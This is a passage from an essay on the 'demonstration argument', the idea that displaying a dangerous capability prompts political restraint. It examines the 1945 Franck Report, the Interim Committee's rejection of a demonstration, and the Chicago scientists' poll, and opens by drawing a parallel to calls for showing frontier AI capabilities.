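# Demonstrating New Weapons to Force Political Action: The Atomic Bomb, Sputnik and AI

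## The atomic bomb in 1945 and what counts as a demonstration

The demonstration argument is the claim that showing a dangerous new capability will lead governments to restrain it. It developed in the United States in the spring of 1945, when some of the scientists behind the first atomic bombs argued that how the world first saw the weapon would affect whether governments could agree to control it. They wanted international control, which means placing a dangerous technology under a body with authority over all states.

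The argument has returned with artificial intelligence because here too some of the people closest to the technology believe it poses a danger that most politicians have not grasped. Some of them conclude that written warnings will not be enough, and that governments will not act until someone builds or shows more capable frontier models (models at or near the highest capability reached so far).

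### The bomb project and its committees

In December 1938 two German chemists discovered that uranium atoms can split. The following August Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin D. Roosevelt that a chain reaction of these splits might lead to powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. War broke out in Europe on September 1, 1939, and Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, did not go through the letter with Roosevelt until October 11, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Roosevelt approved production of a bomb in January 1942, six weeks after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. That August the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build it in secret, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*.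 The Manhattan Project took its name from this district.

The project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago (the name was a cover) designed reactors and worked on plutonium, an element that can fuel a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction there in December 1942. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs themselves under J. Robert Oppenheimer. From 1943 the center of the work moved from Chicago to the newer sites, and the Department of Energy writes that the Chicago laboratory's role became increasingly secondary and that morale suffered. While Los Alamos was still getting its bombs ready, a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report, which urged a demonstration.

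*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) gives fear of a German bomb as the main reason for the scientists' initiative. The work continued after Germany surrendered on May 7, 1945. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, had told the new president in an April briefing paper that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" (in Burr's 2005 collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Japan was by then losing badly but still fighting. American bombers had leveled nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed 90,000 people in a single March night, according to *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (Teaching American History, 1945). Allied military leaders believed that only an invasion would bring unconditional surrender.

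Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died on April 12, got his first full briefing on the bomb on April 25 from Groves and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. It lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Groves supplied 23 pages on the project, and Stimson supplied a three-page memo. Stimson warned that the weapon might completely destroy modern civilization if left unchecked after the war, and that the United States could not expect to remain the only country that had it. In *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that whether to share the weapon with other nations, and on what terms, would become "a primary question of our foreign relations". He ended the memo with a plan for a select committee to recommend what the government should do.

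That committee first met on May 9, as the Interim Committee, so named because a permanent body was meant to replace it later. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes its official task, which covered wartime controls and publicity as well as postwar research and legislation. The committee also discussed how to use the bomb. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as alternate. The members included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, all leading figures in wartime science. Ralph Bard came from the Navy Department and William Clayton from the State Department, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, represented Truman. Groves and General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, attended several meetings but were not members. Groves later said that the committee was meant less to give advice than to show Americans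 and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made such decisions alone.

The committee's Scientific Panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, and Arthur Compton, who had founded the Chicago laboratory and was Karl's brother. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the panel was supposed to connect the project's scientists with the policymakers. On June 2, Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff on the committee's conclusions. Some of them decided a second opinion was needed, which led to the Franck Report.

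From that spring on, the order of events matters almost to the day.

| Date (1945) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 12 | Roosevelt dies; Truman becomes president |
| April 25 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman |
| May 7 | Germany surrenders |
| May 9 | The Interim Committee meets for the first time |
| May 31 | Lawrence raises the idea of a demonstration; the committee rejects it |
| June 1 | The committee recommends bombing Japan as soon as possible, without warning |
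| June 11 | The Franck Report urges a demonstration |
| June 16 | The Scientific Panel sees "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" |
| June 21 | The committee sides with the panel |
| July 16 | Los Alamos scientists explode the first atomic device, in the Trinity test |
| August 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| August 9 | The United States bombs Nagasaki |
| August 14 | Japan surrenders |

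### Five kinds of event

People in 1945 used the word "demonstration" loosely, and historians still do. The museum's account lists six options that planners had that spring, including a demonstration before observers and a demonstration "against a military target", which is hard to distinguish from an attack. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* uses "military demonstration" for what the Scientific Panel favored, which was dropping the bomb on Japan. If the word covers both exploding a bomb on an empty island and destroying a city, the question of whether demonstrations work is too vague to answer.

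A demonstration shows a capability to a chosen audience in order to change what that audience believes and does. In 1945 there were two proposed audiences for the atomic bomb, each with a different purpose. On May 31, Lawrence suggested demonstrating it to the Japanese to get them to surrender. The Franck Report proposed showing it to the nations of the world to bring about an agreement on its control. A demonstration could easily achieve one of these purposes and fail at the other, so an objection to using one to make Japan surrender doesn't necessarily apply to using one to win Soviet agreement on control.

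A test is a trial run to learn whether a device works, regardless of who sees it. The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) defines tests slightly more broadly, to include trials that improve a design, measure a weapon's effects or check its safety. Trinity was a test under both definitions. The department leaves the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs off its list because the purpose of those explosions was to end the war. Marshall suggested to the Interim Committee that the United States invite two prominent Soviet scientists to watch Trinity. Their presence would have made it a demonstration as well as a test, but the United States never invited them.

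Using a weapon in combat may also demonstrate it to others. The Target Committee, the group of officers and scientists who drew up the list of Japanese cities, had two psychological aims for the first bombing. According to the minutes of its May meetings, it wanted the greatest possible effect on Japan and an event "sufficiently spectacular for the importance of the weapon to be internationally recognized" (Target Committee, 1945). The committee rated Kyoto highly on psychological grounds because it thought the city's people were better able to grasp what such a weapon meant. Stimson later struck Kyoto from the list.

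Disclosure is telling others that a capability exists, or how it works, without showing it in action. In September 1944, before there was any bomb to show, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project and seek an agreement on its control (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944; "tube alloys" was the British code name). The following June, the Scientific Panel proposed in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that before using the bomb, the United States should tell Russia, France and China that it had made considerable progress and would welcome suggestions on how to cooperate. The panel intended this as a step before military use, not a substitute for it.

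A warning shot is a limited harm or near miss, usually unplanned, that reveals a larger danger. The Target Committee discussed an accident that could have become one. If a bomber had to bring the uranium bomb back and could not land normally, the crew had no good place to drop it, because water leaking into the casing would set off a nuclear reaction. The best emergency plan was to remove the gunpowder from the firing mechanism and crash-land. A nuclear accident on a Pacific airfield would have exposed some of the danger of atomic weapons to the world without anyone having planned it.

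Three cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A trial explosion that no hostile observer sees is a test, and it becomes a demonstration only if somebody uses the results to influence a chosen audience. A bombing whose planners picked the target partly to impress onlookers is both combat use and a demonstration, and one can judge its success in each role separately. An accident that frightens the public is a warning shot rather than a demonstration, however much it changes minds, because nobody chose the audience or the purpose.

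### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the demonstration argument has five premises:

1. Words have not moved leaders, and sight will.
2. Leaders who are moved will choose joint restraint over a race.
3. What the display teaches rivals costs less than the display gains.
4. No cheaper evidence would do.
5. Whoever makes the display controls its manner, its timing and its follow-up.

The argument depends on all of them. For example, if leaders respond to a display by racing, a vivid display is worse than a dull one.

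Premise 1 draws on a series of failed attempts at persuasion. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Roosevelt and Churchill to begin international talks early. They refused, and the same 1944 agreement that recorded their refusal called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Later that month Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson about the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Burr cites historians who think the two men were worried by Roosevelt's easy assumption that an Anglo-American monopoly could last. In March 1945, according to the CERN Courier, Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt on the bomb's long-range consequences and had Einstein write to ask for an appointment, but Roosevelt died within weeks. The premise concerns only words that urge restraint, since Einstein's 1939 letter had urged research and the government did eventually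 build the bomb. On this view, seeing a new capability should produce a political reckoning, in which leaders come to treat it as a problem that needs new rules or institutions, whether or not these then succeed.

Premise 2 is a prediction that, after a display, governments on all sides will choose an agreement over a stockpile. It is separate from premise 1 because a leader can grasp the danger and still not want an agreement. On May 31 the Interim Committee's members concluded that the United States should try to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons in case international relations got worse. Stimson also told Truman that they generally favored international agreements under which all nuclear research would be public and open to inspection, and that, failing such agreements, the country should produce as much fissionable material as it could. All three positions were responses to the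 same belief about how powerful the bomb was.

Premise 3 is about what a display gives away. Even if the host reveals nothing about design, an explosion shows every rival that the weapon is possible, which Franck and colleagues recognized might be the most useful single fact for a government still relying on guesswork. The host therefore loses some of its head start, the time it has before rivals can match its capability. After hearing from the industrialists who had built the plants, the Interim Committee put the American lead over the Soviet Union in production facilities at three to ten years. How much of that lead is worth giving up depends on both the chance of an agreement and its quality. A fair chance of real international control might justify losing a year or two, while the same chance of a treaty without inspections probably would not.

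Premise 4 is that other ways of making the point would not have convinced the people who mattered. In 1945 the alternatives to a display included private briefings, disclosure of the kind the Scientific Panel proposed, and having a few foreign scientists attend a test that was going to happen anyway. Each would have revealed fewer secrets or killed fewer people than a bombing, and some would have revealed less than a special display on an island. Because the premise is about a particular audience, it could be true of a president but not of a physicist advising Stalin.

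On premise 5, the same explosion can look like an offer or a threat, depending on who is invited, what the host says beforehand and what the host proposes afterward. The argument assumes that one actor can decide all three. In 1945 the people who most wanted a demonstration could not. The Chicago scientists could write a report. The four scientists on the panel had more access, but even they told Stimson that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems the bomb had created. The government would have staged any demonstration, with Groves's organization supplying the bomb and Truman deciding what to say about it.

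## The Franck Report's proposal and the case against it

When Arthur Compton asked James Franck to head the chemistry division of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, Franck agreed on the condition that he could give his views on using the bomb to someone at the highest level of government once it was ready, if no other country had built one first. His grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel, recounts this in a biographical article (2010). Franck had already worked on a new weapon during the First World War, when he served in Germany's poison gas program. He served first at the front and later in Berlin, where he and his colleagues tested gas masks on themselves in a room full of gas.

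On June 5, 1945, Franck wrote a first draft of his views. The next day Compton set up six panels of Chicago scientists to think about atomic energy after the war, and he chose Franck to lead the one on social and political questions. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch did most of the writing, though he later credited Franck and Szilard with the emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The group finished in five days.

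### Why secrecy and a uranium monopoly would fail

The Franck Report first considers whether the United States could stay safe without an agreement. One way was to keep the bomb secret. Franck and his colleagues thought this would work for a few years at most, because scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics. The British knew nearly everything the Americans did, apart from some engineering processes. Soviet physicists had understood the essentials by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the Americans tried to hide them. Secrecy would be even harder in peacetime, when the project's staff would scatter to universities and continue closely related work.

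Another way was to corner the supply of uranium. Countries friendly to the United States controlled the largest known deposits, but they didn't control the old mines in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium at home. The committee didn't know how large the Soviet deposits were, but it argued that a country with a fifth of the world's land probably had plenty of uranium, and that American security shouldn't depend on the chance that it didn't. General Groves had more faith in this approach. He was secretly trying to gain control of the world's supply of thorium, another possible source of bomb material, and he thought controlling the ores was even more important to an American monopoly than secrecy.

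The remaining option was to build more and better bombs than anyone else. The committee granted that American industry could do it but doubted that it would protect American cities. A rival who expected to lose a long race would have a reason to strike early, and could plant bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together. The committee estimated that within ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. A country that could spare ten tons of such material for a surprise attack might destroy 500 square miles or more. The only defense the committee could think of, short of an agreement, was to break up the big cities and spread their people and factories across the country. It admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult and included it mostly to show what the country would face without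 an agreement.

Without an agreement, the committee expected the arms race to begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration of the existence of nuclear weapons". "Demonstration" here covers any first revelation, including an attack on a city, so the committee believed that showing the bomb to anyone, for any reason, would start the race. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the head start the United States already had, and eight to ten to draw level if the United States kept working. The first Soviet test came in 1949.

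### If agreement was possible, and if it was not

The committee's proposal depended on whether one thought the great powers could agree on control. The committee was fairly hopeful about their motives. It reasoned that the crowded countries of Western Europe had no chance of surviving an atomic war, and that even the Soviet Union, which had room to spread out, would not want to lose Moscow and Leningrad in an instant. If everyone wanted to avoid such a war, the only obstacle to an agreement was a lack of trust.

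The first showing mattered so much to the committee because a government that had secretly built the bomb and then dropped it without warning would have a hard time persuading others that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The committee instead proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. (In June 1945 "United Nations" mainly meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan.) The United States could then tell them, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." It would offer to renounce the weapon and join the others in supervising it.

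The committee outlined ways to supervise an agreement, because it did not want one that relied on signatures alone. The simplest method was to ration uranium ore. Resident agents of an international board would watch the mines, and no country would get enough ore to make bomb material on a large scale. This would also have ruled out nuclear power. A second method, which required more trust, would let countries produce what they liked while inspectors kept track of every pound of uranium. Producers might also have to dilute the purified material, so that nobody could use it in a bomb without first spending two or three years developing a way to purify it again. Under either method, any country that obstructed the inspectors would count as having left the agreement.

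If an agreement was unlikely, the committee advised the United States to show nothing and lengthen its lead, because a demonstration would start the arms race and do nothing to stop it. The timing mattered because production was still in its first stage, which relied on a rare form of uranium and needed enormous plants. The committee believed a second stage was close, in which the United States could turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material and have a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the committee thought it better to keep other governments unsure whether the bomb worked at all. This is premise 3 of the demonstration argument, on what rivals learn from a display. The scientists who proposed the demonstration took it seriously enough to recommend against one if countries did not trust each other.

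The Franck Report also warned that following its advice on secrecy could backfire. If the public would not pay for further research without first seeing a demonstration, enough information might still leak to start an arms race, and the United States would be badly placed to compete. Secrecy might also make other countries more suspicious of the project.

The committee thought an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy trust if agreement was possible and give away the secret too soon if it was not. Its conclusion that such an attack was a bad choice depends on how much the bomb would shorten the war. The committee thought the effect would probably be small, because ordinary bombing would already have burned most of Japan's big cities and the first atomic bombs would be small and inefficient. Franck had written in his June 5 draft that the bomb would probably not be needed to defeat Japan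 or shorten the war much.

The committee would still have let the United States use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or at least evacuate a particular region. Other nations would then share the responsibility. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that historians have too often turned this conditional position into a flat rejection of the bomb, in some cases by reprinting the report without the passages stating the conditions. He calls the committee's reasons tactical rather than ethical. That seems mostly right, although the committee described the bomb as an indiscriminate means of killing civilians and compared it to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used.

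### The choice as a small calculation

The committee used no numbers to weigh a demonstration against secrecy. What follows is a reconstruction of its reasoning.

Take secrecy as the baseline and give it a value of zero. Let p be the chance that a demonstration brings about an agreement, A the gain if it does, and d the loss from an earlier arms race if it doesn't. A demonstration is then worth, on average,

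pA − (1 − p)d

and it beats secrecy when this is positive, which happens when

p > d / (A + d).

Someone who thinks an agreement would do nine units of good and an early race one unit of harm should want a demonstration if its chance of success is above 10%. For someone who expects a weaker agreement that does three units of good and an early race that does two units of harm, the threshold is 40%. Two people could therefore agree about how Stalin was likely to respond, both putting the chance of success at 25%, and still disagree about whether to hold the demonstration.

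The possibility of a leak, which worried the committee, lowers the threshold. If there is a chance s that secrecy fails and the race starts just as early, the expected loss from secrecy is sd, and the threshold falls to (1 − s)d / (A + d). With even odds of a leak, a threshold of 0.1 falls to 0.05 and one of 0.4 falls to 0.2.

Secrecy was not what the government had in mind, however. On June 1 the Interim Committee had recommended bombing Japan as soon as possible, and an attack would start the race just as surely as a demonstration would. If q is the chance of agreement after an attack, and W is whatever the attack gains over a demonstration by ending the war sooner, the demonstration is the better choice when

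(p − q)(A + d) > W.

A demonstration that raises the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points is worth two units with the first set of numbers and one with the second, to be weighed against W. Because the committee was willing to use the bomb later if the demonstration failed, W is mostly the harm done by delay, plus the loss of the bomb used and of any surprise. Someone could care as much about arms control as Franck did and still reject the proposal. Anyone who believes, as some of Franck's colleagues did, that an attack would make agreement more likely than a demonstration would, so that q is greater than p, should prefer the attack even if it does nothing to shorten the war.

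This simple model assumes that the loss of a head start can be weighed against a treaty on a single scale. That is a strong assumption, but the model helps separate the disagreements of 1945. Some were about p, the chance that a demonstration would lead to agreement, and those that dominated the discussion in Washington were about W.

### Delivery and censorship

On June 12 Franck, Compton and Compton's deputy Norman Hilberry took the report to Washington for Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide told Franck that the secretary was out of town, which was untrue. They left the report with one of Stimson's assistants, and nobody is certain that Stimson ever read it. Rabinowitch later said the scientists felt surrounded by a "soundproof wall". He said they could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction.

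Compton attached a cover note complaining that the report took no account of the lives the bomb would probably save, or of the world's need for an adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Kirstein points out that Compton left out the conditions under which the committee would have accepted an attack. Two weeks later George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, described the report to Stimson as opposing the bomb's use "against any enemy country at this time". So even if Stimson took an interest, he may have known the proposal only as a refusal to use the weapon.

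The public got an altered version of the report. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify it, to help the Chicago scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. According to Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), the Manhattan Project's censors sent back eight changes in February, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, published the result in May.

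Some of the changes protected technical information. The censors cut references to thorium and changed the committee's description of the bomb from a "million" times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a "thousand" times, probably because the larger number was a clue to the hydrogen bomb. The smaller figure still appears in quotations from the report. Other changes had no technical purpose that Wellerstein can see. The censors removed a sentence in which the committee called the manner of the bomb's first appearance "of great, perhaps fateful importance", and another in which it warned that a surprise attack might destroy the chances of an agreement. Those two sentences are the core of the case for a demonstration, and the censors cut them just as officials in Washington were working out a plan for international control.

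The censors tried hardest to hide a single sentence about Germany, which they typed over with x's and then inked out. Wellerstein read it on an original copy in 2014. The committee had written that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not sure of the word "nascent".

### The Scientific Panel's answer

The official response to the idea of a demonstration came on June 16, when Compton and the three other physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

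Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, point out that the panel had changed the demonstration's intended audience from America's allies to Japan. The panel's finding therefore did not settle whether a demonstration would have helped with the Soviet Union.

The government's request may be part of the explanation. Yoshida and von Hippel write that Stimson requested the panel's view in response to the Franck Report. But von Hippel, in his earlier article on his grandfather, dates the request to the meeting of May 31, before Franck had written his first draft. On that account, the government asked the panel from the start for a demonstration that might end the war "without using the bomb against a live target", and the panel responded to that request.

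The panel did consider the postwar world. Its two-page memo described a split among the project's scientists. Those who wanted a purely technical demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others thought that immediate military use would save American lives and also improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel said it was closer to the second group. In terms of the calculation above, it thought q was at least as large as p. The panel gave no argument for this in the memo, even though this was its only real answer to the Franck Report.

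The panel's opinion on Japan may also deserve less weight. "We didn't know beans about the military situation," Oppenheimer said later, as Louis Morton records in his history for the U.S. Army (1957). The panel's members did not know whether Japan might surrender by other means, or whether an invasion was inevitable.

They may not have been unanimous either. On August 9 the physicist Karl Darrow wrote down Lawrence's account, which was that he had favored a demonstration and had argued over it with the other scientists for about an hour. Lawrence wrote back on August 17, after Japan's surrender, that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes and that Oppenheimer had argued hardest that nothing short of destroying a city would be convincing. It is unclear from the letters who was right. Darrow wrote while the conversation was fresh in his memory, and by the time Lawrence replied, the bombing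 looked like a success.

The Interim Committee sided with the panel on June 21. It also adopted a much weaker version of the panel's proposal to consult the main allies beforehand. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, the committee decided that Truman should mention to the Soviets at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

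### Duds, scarce bombs and prisoners

Stimson later wrote that "nothing would have been more damaging to our effort" than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud, and he called this a real possibility. Some people in Washington doubted that the bomb would work. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that it would never go off. The planned test in New Mexico would show whether the plutonium bomb worked on the ground, but, as the U.S. Army history notes, it would not prove that a bomb dropped from an airplane would explode.

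The danger of a dud is a good reason not to announce a demonstration over Japan before anyone had tried the weapon. It is a much weaker reason to reject the desert demonstration that Franck's committee proposed. The United States could have tested the bomb in private first, as it did in July, and then repeated the explosion from a tower in front of guests. There was also a second kind of bomb, which used uranium and a simpler mechanism. In April, Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, had called it the more certain and more powerful of the two. A bomb that failed over a city would also have been embarrassing, and it would have left its uranium or plutonium in Japan.

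The shortage of bombs seems like a stronger objection. The United States would have only two ready in early August. Using one on an empty island would have left one, and Groves thought that it would take two to end the war.

The shortage would be brief, however. In April Groves expected to have a plutonium bomb ready about every ten days from late August. On July 24 Stimson showed Truman a newer schedule, which Wellerstein reproduces: one plutonium bomb about August 6, another about August 24, perhaps three in September, and with luck seven or more in December. With the uranium bomb, that made about six by the end of September, and the army did not plan to invade Japan until November 1. The project then ran ahead of schedule, and on August 10 Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready within about a week.

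A demonstration would therefore have delayed the United States by perhaps two or three weeks. People were dying every day that the war went on, and anyone who thought two bombs in quick succession would end it had a reason to begin as soon as possible. But the objection is then about the harm done by a few more weeks of war, and the committee would reply that an arms race could do far more.

James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, feared that if the United States announced where in Japan it would explode a bomb, the Japanese "might bring our boys who were prisoners of war to that area". This is an objection to an announced demonstration on Japanese soil, but not to one in an American desert or on a Pacific island under American control. An unannounced explosion over Japan would also avoid the problem, but fewer people would be watching.

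### Would a demonstration have moved Japan's leaders?

Even a bomb that worked perfectly might not have impressed the people who had to decide whether to surrender. Yoshida and von Hippel examined two demonstrations that the panel probably considered.

One option was a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometers wide. A bomb set off above the middle would have done no damage on land, though it might have hit some fishing boats and coastal ships. At the May 31 meeting Oppenheimer had said the visual effect of an atomic bombing would be tremendous, with a brilliant glow rising to 10,000 or 20,000 feet. But the fireball from a 20-kiloton bomb is brightest about a second and a half after the explosion and only a tenth as bright by about eight seconds. Few officials would have seen the explosion, some who did might have gone blind, and by morning there would have been nothing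 to inspect.

The other possibility was to bomb a forest in the mountains within 50 kilometers of Tokyo. People in the capital would have seen the flash, and the explosion would have burned and flattened an area three kilometers across, which Japanese scientists and generals could have walked through. Yoshida and von Hippel think this could possibly have done as much to end the war as bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or more.

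This is less odd than it sounds, because the real bombings were far from Japan's leaders. Hiroshima is about 700 kilometers from Tokyo and Nagasaki about 950. News of Hiroshima reached the capital through the army. Officers on the spot reported it accurately, but the army's leadership played it down and reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb could have been conventional. The military advised the public that a white cloth would protect them from the flash. A burned forest close enough for the cabinet to visit would have been harder to explain away, although it would not have shown what the bomb did to people.

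Alex Wellerstein doubts that a demonstration would have worked, because historians still disagree about whether the actual bombings caused the surrender. The Soviet Union declared war and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria between the two bombings, and many historians, including Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, think the invasion mattered more than the bombs. Yoshida and von Hippel lean toward this view. Wellerstein is less sure, but he thinks that if destroying a city was not enough on its own, a harmless explosion would probably have done even less. One piece of evidence for the bomb's importance is that Emperor Hirohito, in his broadcast announcing the surrender, mentioned the enemy's new and cruel bomb but not the Soviet invasion. The bomb may have been what moved him, or only the reason he thought the Japanese public would accept.

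Wellerstein also argues that destroying a city after a demonstration would have looked like carrying out a terrorist threat, because the United States would already have admitted that the bomb was more than just another weapon. Franck's committee expected the opposite, since other nations would have had a say and would share the responsibility. Who is right probably depends on whether the allies would have approved in advance, and nobody asked them. Wellerstein thinks the idea never had much chance because a demonstration would have forced American leaders to decide whether the bomb was a legitimate weapon of war before they were ready to.

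The committee's main hope was an agreement with the Soviet Union, which none of this directly addresses. Yoshida and von Hippel are also pessimistic about that. They write that, given Stalin's paranoia, holding back the bomb and offering international control perhaps would not have prevented the arms race. Von Hippel reports that the historian David Holloway goes further and argues that the United States could have done nothing to stop Stalin from wanting his own bomb. If Holloway is right, p was close to zero, and the committee's own reasoning leads to its second recommendation, to keep quiet.

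### The Chicago poll

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, find out how many colleagues of the seven members of Franck's committee agreed with them. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. Each person put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels collected 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding the Argonne site and the patent division.

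| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way would best serve the military aim of "prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost to our armed forces" | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold an "experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then give a new opportunity for surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
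| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development of the weapons "as secret as possible" and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

People have interpreted these numbers very differently. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, notes that 87% of the voters chose an option that allowed military use, while 72% chose one that began with a demonstration and then gave Japan a chance to surrender. Both figures are correct because options 2 and 3 count toward each.

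Option 2, the most popular, is hard to interpret because nobody defined "military demonstration". It could have meant a limited attack on a military base that spared most civilians. Kirstein notes that people at the time also used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a city. If the 69 people who chose it had an attack in mind, 92 of the 150, or 61%, wanted the first bomb to fall on a Japanese target. If they meant something closer to a show of force, 83% favored some sort of demonstration first. Compton took the result as support for using the bomb. When Washington asked for his opinion on July 23, he said his vote was with the majority and that the United States should use the bomb, but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender".

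The poll is also a poor measure of support for Franck's actual proposal. Option 4, which got 16 votes, comes closest to a demonstration for the world. Option 5, which got three, resembles the committee's advice if countries could not trust one another. But none of the options mentioned the Soviet Union or international control, and three of the five concerned how to make Japan surrender, so someone who agreed entirely with Franck could have found it hard to choose.

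The date of the poll matters because people voting before the Trinity test on July 16 did not know whether the bomb would work, while votes cast afterward might reflect what some people had heard about the explosion. One transcript of Daniels's memo dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18". But the Interim Committee (1945) headed the notes of its meeting the next day "Thursday, 19 July 1945", so July 18 was a Wednesday, and either the weekday or the number in the transcript is wrong. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before Trinity. The last Thursday before the test was July 12, which someone copying the memo could easily misread as July 18. July 12 is therefore the most likely date, and the 150 participants probably voted before the test.

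The poll came about a month too late to affect the Scientific Panel, which had given its answer on June 16. The U.S. Army history nevertheless gives the impression that Stimson passed the poll's results to the panel along with the Franck Report.

Some people at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, wanted the bomb used at once because others would be watching. On the day of the Trinity test, George Parker, a chemist there, wrote to Compton that such an "impressive weapon" would help American diplomacy tame the Soviet Union. He wanted it used without warning. Parker and Franck both expected the sight of the bomb to affect Moscow, Parker through fear and Franck through trust.

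### What Truman heard

As far as historians can tell, nobody proposed a demonstration to President Truman. Wellerstein writes that Truman was never asked or told about the idea, and that Groves and the military gave it little thought. The idea got no further than Stimson's office and the Interim Committee, and both had dealt with it by late June.

Truman did hear about the danger when Stimson and Groves briefed him in April. The historian Peter Kuznick cites Truman's admission that he feared during the briefing that so powerful a weapon could end up destroying the whole world. On July 25, after a full report on Trinity, Truman wrote in his diary that the bomb might be the "fire destruction" foretold in the Bible. The April briefing, which lasted 45 minutes or less, seems to have frightened him three months before anyone had seen an atomic explosion. This counts against premise 1 of the demonstration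 argument, that words do not move leaders. But Truman lacked a proposal that connected his fear to how the United States first showed the bomb.

Kirstein says that one letter against the bomb, from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, may have reached Truman. On July 17, Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. The petition did not mention a demonstration. Groves held it until August 1, a week after the final order to bomb Japan. Stimson's office then decided that there was no point in sending it on to Truman, who was out of the country.

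## Building and using the bomb in order to warn the world

Eighteen months before he organized the petition, Szilard wanted the United States to use the bomb. On January 14, 1944, he wrote to Vannevar Bush that every uranium deposit had to come under rigid control, by force if necessary. He thought such political action would hardly be possible "unless high-efficiency atomic bombs have actually been used in this war" and the public had fully grasped their power. Hargittai (2023), who quotes the letter in *Leo Szilard*, writes that Szilard even thought a preventive war might be needed to shock the world into stopping the spread of the weapon. Szilard also urged Bush to speed up the work, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

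The Franck Report, which Szilard signed in June 1945, proposed showing the world the bomb before the United States used it on anyone. His 1944 letter expresses the rival view, which several other scientists came to hold, that only a finished bomb, or only a destroyed city, would make people see that war had to end.

It is hard to say when Szilard changed his mind. Hargittai dates his doubts to Germany's surrender in May 1945. But Szilard's memorandum for Roosevelt that March already made a different argument, that an enemy could smuggle a fairly small number of bombs into American cities and set them off later, so the United States needed international control for its own safety. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, describes him as working for a demonstration as early as the summer of 1942, which is hard to reconcile with the 1944 letter unless he went back and forth. In a 1960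 interview, Szilard said he didn't believe "staging a demonstration was the real issue", because forcing a sudden end to the war by threatening violence was as immoral as using it, and the United States could have negotiated.

### Compton, Teller and Conant

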